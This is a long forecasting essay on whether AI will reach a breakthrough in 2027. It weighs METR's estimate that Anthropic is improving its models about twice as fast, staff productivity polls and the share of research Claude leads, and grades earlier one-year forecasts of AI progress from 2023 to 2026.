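| Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spring 2026 | 1.6 | 1.2 times |
| Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | 4 | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic staff using the best internal model, autumn 2026 | 12 | 2.6 times |

Anthropic's own estimate for the middle row was less than 2, which is consistent.

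Human judgement is the remaining limit, because a laboratory that picks the wrong experiment gains little from running it sooner. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, describes a map by Epoch AI of 62 tasks in AI research and engineering. AI already leads in writing code, generating training data and launching training runs. People still choose what to work on, divide up the compute and decide which models to release, and AI only helps them think. Epoch calls these ratings best guesses.

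Suppose the ECI gains 15 points a year, half from research and half from larger training runs, and that the two halves simply add up. If AI doubles the speed of research while compute grows as before, the yearly gain rises to 15 + 7.5 = 22.5 points, only 1.5 times the usual pace. To double the overall pace, research would have to run three times as fast for the whole year. If research speed doubled only in the middle of the year, that year's gain would be 18.75 points, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year.

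### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic publishes the most detailed measure of how much research AI does. According to Globaia, the company divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rated Claude's part in each, every month, from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). At level 4 Claude "leads": it takes a high-level request and does most of the task, and a person approves the result. The share of work at that level rose quickly in 2026:

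| Month | Share of work that Claude led |
|---|---|
| March | 1% |
| April | 3% |
| May | 12% |
| June | 14% |
| July | 22% |
| August | 26% |

By August, Claude was collaborating or leading in more than 90% of the work, but no task was fully automated.

Claude also did most of the rating. Its ratings matched those of staff exactly 59% of the time and came within one level 97% of the time. This is limited evidence that the ratings are accurate, because nearly all the work was at two levels by August, and two raters who assigned levels at random in the August proportions would agree exactly about half the time. Two members of staff rating the same task agreed only 35% of the time, so the levels are hard to tell apart even for people who do the work. The rise from 1% to 26% is too large to be noise, but a change of a few points in one month could be.

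The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude takes over a task that wasn't delaying the research, the share rises but the next model arrives no sooner.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The announcement is evidence that OpenAI's agents can handle longer tasks, but it contains no estimate of how much faster the company's models improve as a result.

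Anthropic has surveyed its staff to measure the speed-up directly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a twelvefold speed-up for the best internal model, based on informal polls on the company's chat system and interviews. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported a sixfold speed-up. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, doubted even the fourfold figure and asked what question the staff had answered and how long they had spent on it.

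People find it hard to judge their own speed. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. An earlier METR experiment, which Todd cites, found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. METR (2026) explained in February that a later experiment probably measured too small a speed-up, because developers were leaving out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which may have kept some people from taking part. There is no good correction for either error, so a forecaster should not multiply a research budget by 12 based on staff's own estimates.

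### What METR found at Anthropic

METR first measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, then asked why. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied scores for models that nobody outside the company could use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free access to its models for the work.

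What doubled was the yearly improvement of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR compared the period since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, called AECI, on which the company's models had been gaining about 15 points a year and now gained about 29. The uncertainty is considerable:

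| Estimate | Current pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range over other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only random error within one analysis. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is more informative because it shows how much the estimate depends on the analyst's choices. A factor of 1.1 would mean almost no speedup. METR's staff also disagreed, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though most of those on the project settled on a factor of about two.

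METR was confident that the company had not begun to increase its training compute faster, so compute should have contributed no more per year than before. If half of the earlier 15 points a year came from compute, as in the example above, research's contribution must have nearly tripled, from 7.5 points a year to 21.5.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If that means 80% of one doubling, AI alone made progress 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as fast. Under the power relation from Todd's estimate, researchers' true productivity would then be about four times what it would be without AI, compared with twelve times in the staff polls. Both numbers are rough, but they suggest that the polls were too high by a factor of about three.

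The timing fits poorly with the 80% figure. The faster trend started in October 2025, when Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research, and its share was still only 1% in March. METR's explanation is that other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and that AI contributed mostly by assisting people. That is plausible, but it leaves only a few months of data in which AI could have been the main cause.

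Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He argued that the details would show competitors how to go faster, and he agreed that AI was speeding up research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much". One reason to trust METR's judgement is that its team had not expected a large acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

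Anthropic's own estimates had been slightly lower. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Mowshowitz adds two later figures from documents that Anthropic published with its models, of at least 1.5 in September and about 1.7 after that. METR's 1.9 is higher mainly because it includes newer unreleased models.

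These figures are much closer together than the argument over them suggests. A method with an error of half a unit or more cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2. The number matters because Anthropic had made a doubling its early warning threshold. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed that threshold.

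The restriction to well-specified tasks is a more serious weakness. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR said it might be overstating the acceleration for this reason. Much research, such as deciding whether an odd result deserves another month of work, is too messy for a program to grade. If AI has improved at messy tasks only at the old pace, those tasks will increasingly hold back the feedback loop as the rest of the work gets faster.

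### One laboratory or the whole field

The most relevant number in METR's report for a forecast under the capability rule is probably 1.4, because the rule concerns the best model from any developer. This number is also close to the public record, in which the ECI rose about 1.3 times as fast in 2026 as in the previous two years.

METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic may have trailed its competitors in 2025 and spent some of its progress since then catching up, in which case 1.4 is more accurate. Or other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make the field's earlier progress look too fast and its acceleration too small.

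The same disagreement had arisen in the spring over Claude Mythos Preview. Todd calculated that, on AECI, the model represented about six months of progress in two months. The writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale to compare the model with OpenAI's and Google's, and on that scale it looked roughly on trend. Todd notes that even the converted score was probably a little too high, because Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Naam's comparison is better for predicting what the best available AI will do, but less useful for judging whether AI is speeding up AI research, since one company can get much faster while still behind its competitors.

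Todd considered four explanations for the jump: chance, an unusually large training run, a general ability to do long tasks, and AI that had made the researchers much faster. He favoured the first two. METR's results make both less likely, because several later models stayed on the steeper trend and compute did not grow unusually fast.

The public record may also be out of date. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and METR could include them. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see one step up at Mythos and no change in speed since. The ECI will include the newest models only after their release, which is a reason to expect it to run somewhat above its old trend in early 2027.

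### A single jump or a continuing loop

METR saw no obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within twelve months, and it said there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the obstacles changed several times during the project, and it admitted that it might be missing important ones.

A forecast depends more on whether the speed-up will continue than on its exact size. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, put METR's result into its own model on 10 November. According to Globaia, 2027 would bring about two years of progress at the old rate if the present pace holds, and four to five years if each gain speeds up the next. Three writers at Scheme, another publication, replied that METR's data fit a one-off jump as well as a self-reinforcing loop, and suggested that one larger training run might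 have caused the jump. METR's finding on compute counts against that cause, but a change in training methods could have had the same effect.

These scenarios can be compared with the capability rule. The best ECI score rose from 142 in December 2024 to 174 two years later, or about 16 points a year. A breakthrough in 2027 would therefore require a gain of about 32 points. Assume that the whole frontier moves at the stated pace and that a year of progress at the old rate is worth 15 points:

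| Course of 2027 | Years of progress at the old rate | ECI gain | Meets the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's figure for all developers | 1.4 | 21 points | No |
| Anthropic's present pace, for the whole field | 2 | 30 points | No, narrowly |
| The AI Futures Project's loop | 4 to 5 | 60 to 75 points | Yes |

A doubled pace narrowly fails to qualify because the trend that 2027 will be compared with already includes part of the acceleration. METR's finding therefore matters for this forecast mostly as evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research in a feedback loop. The AI Futures model assumes such a loop from the start, so its forecast of four to five years is not evidence for one. The group calls its analysis highly preliminary. The pace also surprised its members, since even the most bullish of them had given a pace this fast less than a 4% chance three months earlier.

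### Readings that would change the forecast

Scores on AECI after October 2026 would be the most useful new evidence. If the loop is real, the scores of Anthropic's next models should rise faster than 29 points a year. If the company made a single jump, they should stay on the 29-point trend line or fall below it. One model above the line would be weak evidence, for the reasons Todd gave about Mythos, but three or four would be hard to dismiss. A similar acceleration at OpenAI or Google would be even stronger evidence, because one company catching up couldn't explain it.

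It would also help to know how the compute a laboratory needs to reach a fixed score changes from year to year. If that amount fell faster and faster, the laboratory's methods would be improving as the growth equation predicts when r is above 1. METR saw such data, but it isn't public.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) argued that even the existing rate of progress required a potentially unsustainable pace of investment. Tripling that rate, unlike doubling it, might therefore mean that AI was transforming research itself. If the tripling spread to the whole field, it would amount to 45 points a year under the capability rule.

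Most of the other impressive numbers measure activity. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once on its main internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Those numbers would be the same whether the agents were removing the main obstacles to progress or testing ideas that nobody would have paid a person to test. Increases in code output and in productivity reported in staff polls have the same weakness. A larger share of work led by Claude is slightly better evidence, especially if that work comes to include choosing experiments, which people still do. These measures also rise together whenever a company deploys a better model internally, so a forecaster should count them as one sign, not four.

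A forecaster can combine the two scenarios by giving each a probability. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the loop takes hold across the field in 2027, a 70% chance of meeting the capability rule if it does, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The total is 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.85 × 0.05, or about 15%. These inputs are judgements, but about seven-tenths of the total comes from the loop. Raising the loop's probability to 30% would raise the forecast to about 25%. Another doubling of Anthropic's code output should barely change the forecast.

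## How one-year forecasts of a breakthrough have turned out

On 31 December 2022 Greg Brockman of OpenAI predicted on Twitter that 2023 would make 2022 look like a "sleepy" year for AI. People did use AI far more in 2023, but it isn't clear that the systems improved any faster. Many forecasts of a big year, like this one, name no measure, so they can be right in one sense and wrong in another. Numerical forecasts have a better record, though many of those for 2025 and 2026 were too low.

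### Forecasts for 2023

Brockman knew more than his readers because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, and he was partly describing that model. But the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) seems to have risen slightly less in 2023 than in 2022. The early scores are too uncertain to be sure.

He was more accurate about adoption. The Ringer (2023) wrote that generative AI became a hit in 2023, though it was invented earlier, and Willison (2023), in *Stuff we figured out about AI in 2023*, called 2023 "the breakthrough year" for large language models. Researchers' median date for AGI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but Grace and colleagues found that the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average. ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' general sense of the pace much more than their view of particular tasks.

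Journalists made similar forecasts with less information. Nieman Lab's *The year AI truly arrives and with it the reckoning* (2022) predicted that ChatGPT would look primitive beside what was coming "as soon as 2023". GPT-4 bears this out, but "as soon as" set no deadline, so the forecast could hardly fail. According to an adaptation by the Macedonian site Civil Media, Kelsey Piper wrote in Vox in January 2023 about the discoveries experts expected that year and asked whether the world was ready for them. GPT-4 fits that expectation, but almost any good model would have done so.

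Piper's colleagues at Future Perfect, a section of Vox, published a list of checkable forecasts, *23 things we think will happen in 2023*. It gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would release GPT-4 that year, mainly because of press rumours. A common way to score such a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. OpenAI did release GPT-4 in 2023, so the forecast scores 0.16, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast. However, it covered only the release, which someone could have predicted correctly without knowing how good GPT-4 would be.

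### Two forecasts for 2026

*Morgan Stanley warns an AI breakthrough Is coming in 2026* (Lichtenberg, Fortune, 13 March 2026) reported that the investment bank expected a transformative leap in AI in the first half of the year, mainly because compute was growing at American laboratories. The bank cited Elon Musk's belief that ten times the compute doubles a model's "intelligence", and said the scaling laws behind this were holding.

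Nobody has a scale on which intelligence doubles, so this premise has no definite meaning. Even if it were true, it wouldn't imply a leap. The compute in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, or 2.2-fold in six months. Under Musk's rule, six months of that growth would make a model about 1.27 times as intelligent (2^0.35), and compute had been growing at that pace for years.

The bank also relied on executives at the laboratories, who were telling investors to expect progress that would "shock" them. The executives may have known about strong unreleased models, but they were also seeking investment, and laboratory leaders make such promises in most years. The report's other evidence was that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 83.0% on GDPVal, a test of economically valuable tasks, which put the model at or above the level of human experts. That is a real achievement, but the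 model already existed and was part of the trend.

Morgan Stanley could gain if clients believed its forecast, because investment banks earn fees when companies raise money, and data centres need a great deal of it. The same report described 15-year data-centre leases with yields of 15%. The bank would lose little if the breakthrough came late, but none of this shows that its analysts skewed the forecast.

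The leap the bank forecast did not come on time. The best ECI score rose by 7.4 points from December 2025 to June 2026, which almost exactly matched the earlier pace. Three new methods arrived in 16 years, and at that rate the chance of another arriving between 13 March and 30 June is about 5%. To raise that chance to 50%, the bank would have needed evidence about 17 times as likely to appear before a breakthrough as at other times.

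A forecast with a deadline shouldn't get credit for later events, because some surprising AI result follows almost any date. Supporters can argue that the leap came a few months late, since the index rose faster after June and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September. Those events do make the forecast's direction look more accurate.

Ben Goertzel, the computer scientist who heads the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, had made nearly the opposite forecast seven weeks earlier. In *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, Goertzel (2026) wrote that the year wouldn't be "defined by a single dramatic breakthrough" and that advances would accumulate steadily. He also expected AI to contribute to long-unsolved mathematical problems, possibly including the Millennium Prize Problems.

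The forecast about mathematics was the best of the year, and it holds up even if the disputed Navier–Stokes proof is excluded. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called the problem arguably the best known in discrete geometry. In July, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions.

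Goertzel's forecast of steady accumulation is also right if progress is measured by the ECI. It is harder to defend in general, because his forecast about mathematics came true and many people would call the autumn's results there a single dramatic breakthrough. Several of his other predictions, such as art with "genuine novelty", have no test.

### One-year forecasts with numbers

In a survey run by AI Digest, 421 people forecast what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results:

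| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a strong human solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
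| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark scores well, with errors in both directions, but they greatly underestimated revenue. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19 billion.

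Most participants joined after seeing AI Digest's newsletter or posts, and half expected that by 2030 machines would beat people at every task. People who expected such machines early forecast 2025 about as accurately as those who expected them later. A forecaster's expected date for AGI is therefore a poor guide to how well they predict the next year.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third. She writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated the scores on every benchmark except FrontierMath. She made her FrontierMath forecast in December 2024, about a week before OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24%. She then published forecasts for the end of 2026, including a best ECI score of 169, which extended the existing trend of about 15 points a year. By November the best score was 174.

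That forecast was five points too low, but a breakthrough forecast would have missed by much more, since doubling the earlier pace required about 184 points. Her forecast of $110 billion in revenue for the three companies was also too low, because OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed $130 billion by the autumn. She was probably wrong to doubt that AI could write a publishable paper for a top mathematics journal. She gave near-complete automation of AI research a 10% chance, and nothing published by early December suggests that it happened.

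Such errors change direction from one period to another. Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in compute, publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. In 2025, forecasters were roughly right about benchmarks but greatly underestimated revenue. A forecaster who corrects for last year's error may therefore overcorrect.

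### Todd's scoring of experts and company leaders

In October 2026 Todd compared the forecasts of several groups with 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, that experts had done better but were still too slow, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. His main figures are:

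| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
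| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |

Todd had predicted more progress on both benchmarks than most of the others, so their misses were larger. Some of the FrontierMath miss is probably due to the correction of the test in June 2026. But the 40% score came before the correction and had already passed his forecast a year early.

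Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel were also too slow, but superforecasters were not always the least accurate. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Superforecasters expected success on eight-hour tasks by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2037.

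The forecast went wrong because the panel in effect expected a return to an older, slower trend. The survey opened on 20 April with a baseline of 1.5 hours. To reach the predicted 3.4 hours by the end of December, the horizon would have to double about every seven months, as it did before 2024. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, it would reach about 6.4 hours. Within three weeks, METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview had already shown most or all of the predicted gain.

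Todd's verdict on company leaders is too kind if forecasts are judged by their deadlines. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) had settled five well-known predictions by August, and only one, the gold medal at the mathematical Olympiad, was a hit. The misses include Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code. The site deliberately picks the loudest claims and counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss. Both assessments can be right, since Todd measured how late the leaders were, while the ledger recorded only whether they met their deadlines.

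The scenario *AI 2027* is an intermediate case. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure later revised to about 75%. At 75%, a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. But revenue grew faster than predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company at $38 billion of annualised revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic had around $65 billion.

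In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam disputes the claim that people underestimated AI at all. He argues that automatically graded tests select unusually tidy tasks, and points to data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of real tasks that AI completes. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Five months at one company is too little evidence to settle the question, and Anthropic has not released comparable data. Still, Naam's evidence is a good reason to limit Todd's conclusion to benchmarks, mathematics and revenue.

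### The mathematics forecasts

The forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In the October 2023 survey of AI researchers, the typical respondent expected AI to prove theorems fit for top journals in 22 years and to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in 27, or by about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024, the median for solving such a problem had moved to about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI claimed such a result less than two years later.

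The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was more optimistic. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. If the chance were the same each year, that would imply about 6% in the first year. Todd gave 7% by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the advances in mathematics. He did so in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

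The Millennium forecasts aren't settled yet because nobody has formally accepted the Navier–Stokes proof. This matters less because OpenAI has published hundreds of other results, and even a forecast of 2030 for advances of this kind would have been too late.

The surveys' general forecasts moved the other way. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people:

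| Survey | Median date |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| October 2023 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 2042 |

In December 2024, the typical forecast date for machines that beat people at every task was twelve years earlier than the one for a machine that solves a famous open problem. This order is partly excusable, since a problem that no human has solved may not count as a human task. More likely, respondents answered each question quickly without checking it against the others. The form of the question also affects the answers. Grace and colleagues found that people who named a year for a 50% chance gave a date 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied one 34 years away.

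2024 couldn't be judged under the rule for expert forecasts until September 2026, when AI Impacts published its December 2024 results. The median had moved by five years, or 21% of the 24 years that had remained, well short of the third that the rule requires. Reasoning models didn't change researchers' expectations as much as ChatGPT had.

The survey has known biases, which may skew its forecasts in opposite directions. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to compile its list. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may also attract people who are optimistic about their own field. Such surveys have not always underestimated the pace of progress. Alexander checked the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey and concluded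 that, on the broadest summary, the experts had been about right.

### How forecasts can be too slow and too dramatic

Most forecasters expected too little from AI in 2026, while Morgan Stanley, which forecast a leap, expected too much. Both errors are possible in the same year because AI can exceed a forecast of the trend while improving at a constant speed, but a leap requires that speed to change.

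Todd explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often made predictions halfway between the old trend and the new one. On the ECI those trends were 8.3 and 15.5 points a year, with a midpoint of about 12. A forecast for 2026 based on that midpoint would have been a score of 167 in December. The actual score in November was 174, seven points above that forecast and ten below the 184 needed for a breakthrough.

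Todd's other mistake was to take a benchmark score's rise from 2% to 4% as a sign that it would later rise from 10% to 12%, when a step of the same size would take it from 10% to about 20%. On the log-odds scale used earlier for FrontierMath, going from 2% to 4% is a rise of 0.7 units, going from 10% to 20% is a rise of 0.8, and going from 10% to 12% is a rise of only 0.2. Forecasters who make this mistake will be surprised each time scores on a benchmark start to climb quickly.

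Forecasters can correct both errors by raising their estimate of ordinary progress. A faster trend also means that progress must be larger to count as a breakthrough, so a run of low forecasts doesn't imply that one is due.

### Incentives and selective memory

Company leaders benefit when investors, customers and recruits expect rapid progress. Goertzel sounded more cautious about 2026, but he also had an interest in promoting his own team's project, which he named among the possible routes to AGI. Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who warn about AI have helped the companies too, because their forecasts of imminent AGI gave the laboratories free publicity and made governments eager to get hold of the technology.

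Sceptics have incentives too. Marcus is well known for doubting language models, so he has more reason than most people not to admit surprise. Todd was defending his own article, which critics had accused of repeating company hype. Marcus can fairly point out that AGI has not arrived as early as the most aggressive forecasts predicted, while Todd can point to AI's progress in mathematics. Hanania's *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* argues that people who predicted very fast improvement in AI have been right, but that the economic transformation many of them expected has not happened.

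Selective memory makes both enthusiasts and sceptics look better than they are. Suppose a breakthrough has a 17% chance each year. An enthusiast who predicts one every December has a 67% chance of being right at least once in six years, and people may remember only that year. A sceptic who always says "not this year" will be right 83% of the time with no more insight. Over many years, the squared-error score, where lower is better, would average 0.83 for the enthusiast, 0.17 for the sceptic and 0.14 for a forecaster who says 17% every year.

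Forecasters who fix a list of predictions in advance cannot choose their examples later. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Six of them explicitly predicted a breakthrough, and the report graded four as hits, one as a partial hit and one as a miss. This rate is better than its overall one mainly because the standard for a hit was low. One hit was DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a landmark in predicting the shapes of proteins. Another was based on three DeepMind papers in mathematics and materials science, and a third partly on a Chinese laboratory's training of an image model in four minutes.

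### Forecasts open for 2027

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke about 2027 at an Amazon conference in December 2026. According to TechRadar's *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (2026), he said the next models would be "like the smartest thing in the universe" and that expectations of AI would have totally changed by the end of 2027. Like Brockman four years earlier, he may well know about models that the public has not seen, and like Brockman he gave no measure. Other open forecasts are more specific:

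| Forecast | Made | Can anyone grade it? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: what people expect of AI will have totally changed by the end of 2027 | December 2026 | No |
| Amodei: AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | January 2025 | Only with an agreed list of tasks |
| Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI: AI could begin to improve itself in a loop by the first half of 2027 | Reported March 2026 | No, because "could" can't fail |
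| Goertzel: human-level AGI in 2027–28 | January 2026 | Not before the end of 2028, and only with a definition |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo: at 65% of their scenario's pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 | February 2026 | Partly, if a company reports full automation of coding |
| State of AI Report: "AGI 2027" | 2026 | No |
| State of AI Report: a team of AI systems that sets its own agenda beats human-led model research on equal time and compute | 2026 | Yes, if someone runs the comparison |
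| Todd: 12% of work tasks done with AI's help by 2027 | August 2025 | Yes, with the same measure as before |

Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei's forecast, the boldest of those with a clear deadline, which he made two to three years ahead. Todd allows for events taking up to three times as long as company leaders predict. If that allowance also applied over this longer period, the event would arrive between 2027 and 2034.

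The forecast about a team of AI systems doing research is the most relevant to the chance of a breakthrough in 2027. A clear win would show that AI can choose research directions as well as carry them out. People still chose the directions at Anthropic in 2026. But only a leading laboratory could run a full-scale comparison, and it might keep the result secret. Todd's forecast is much easier to check, but AI could reach 12% of work tasks in a year without a breakthrough.
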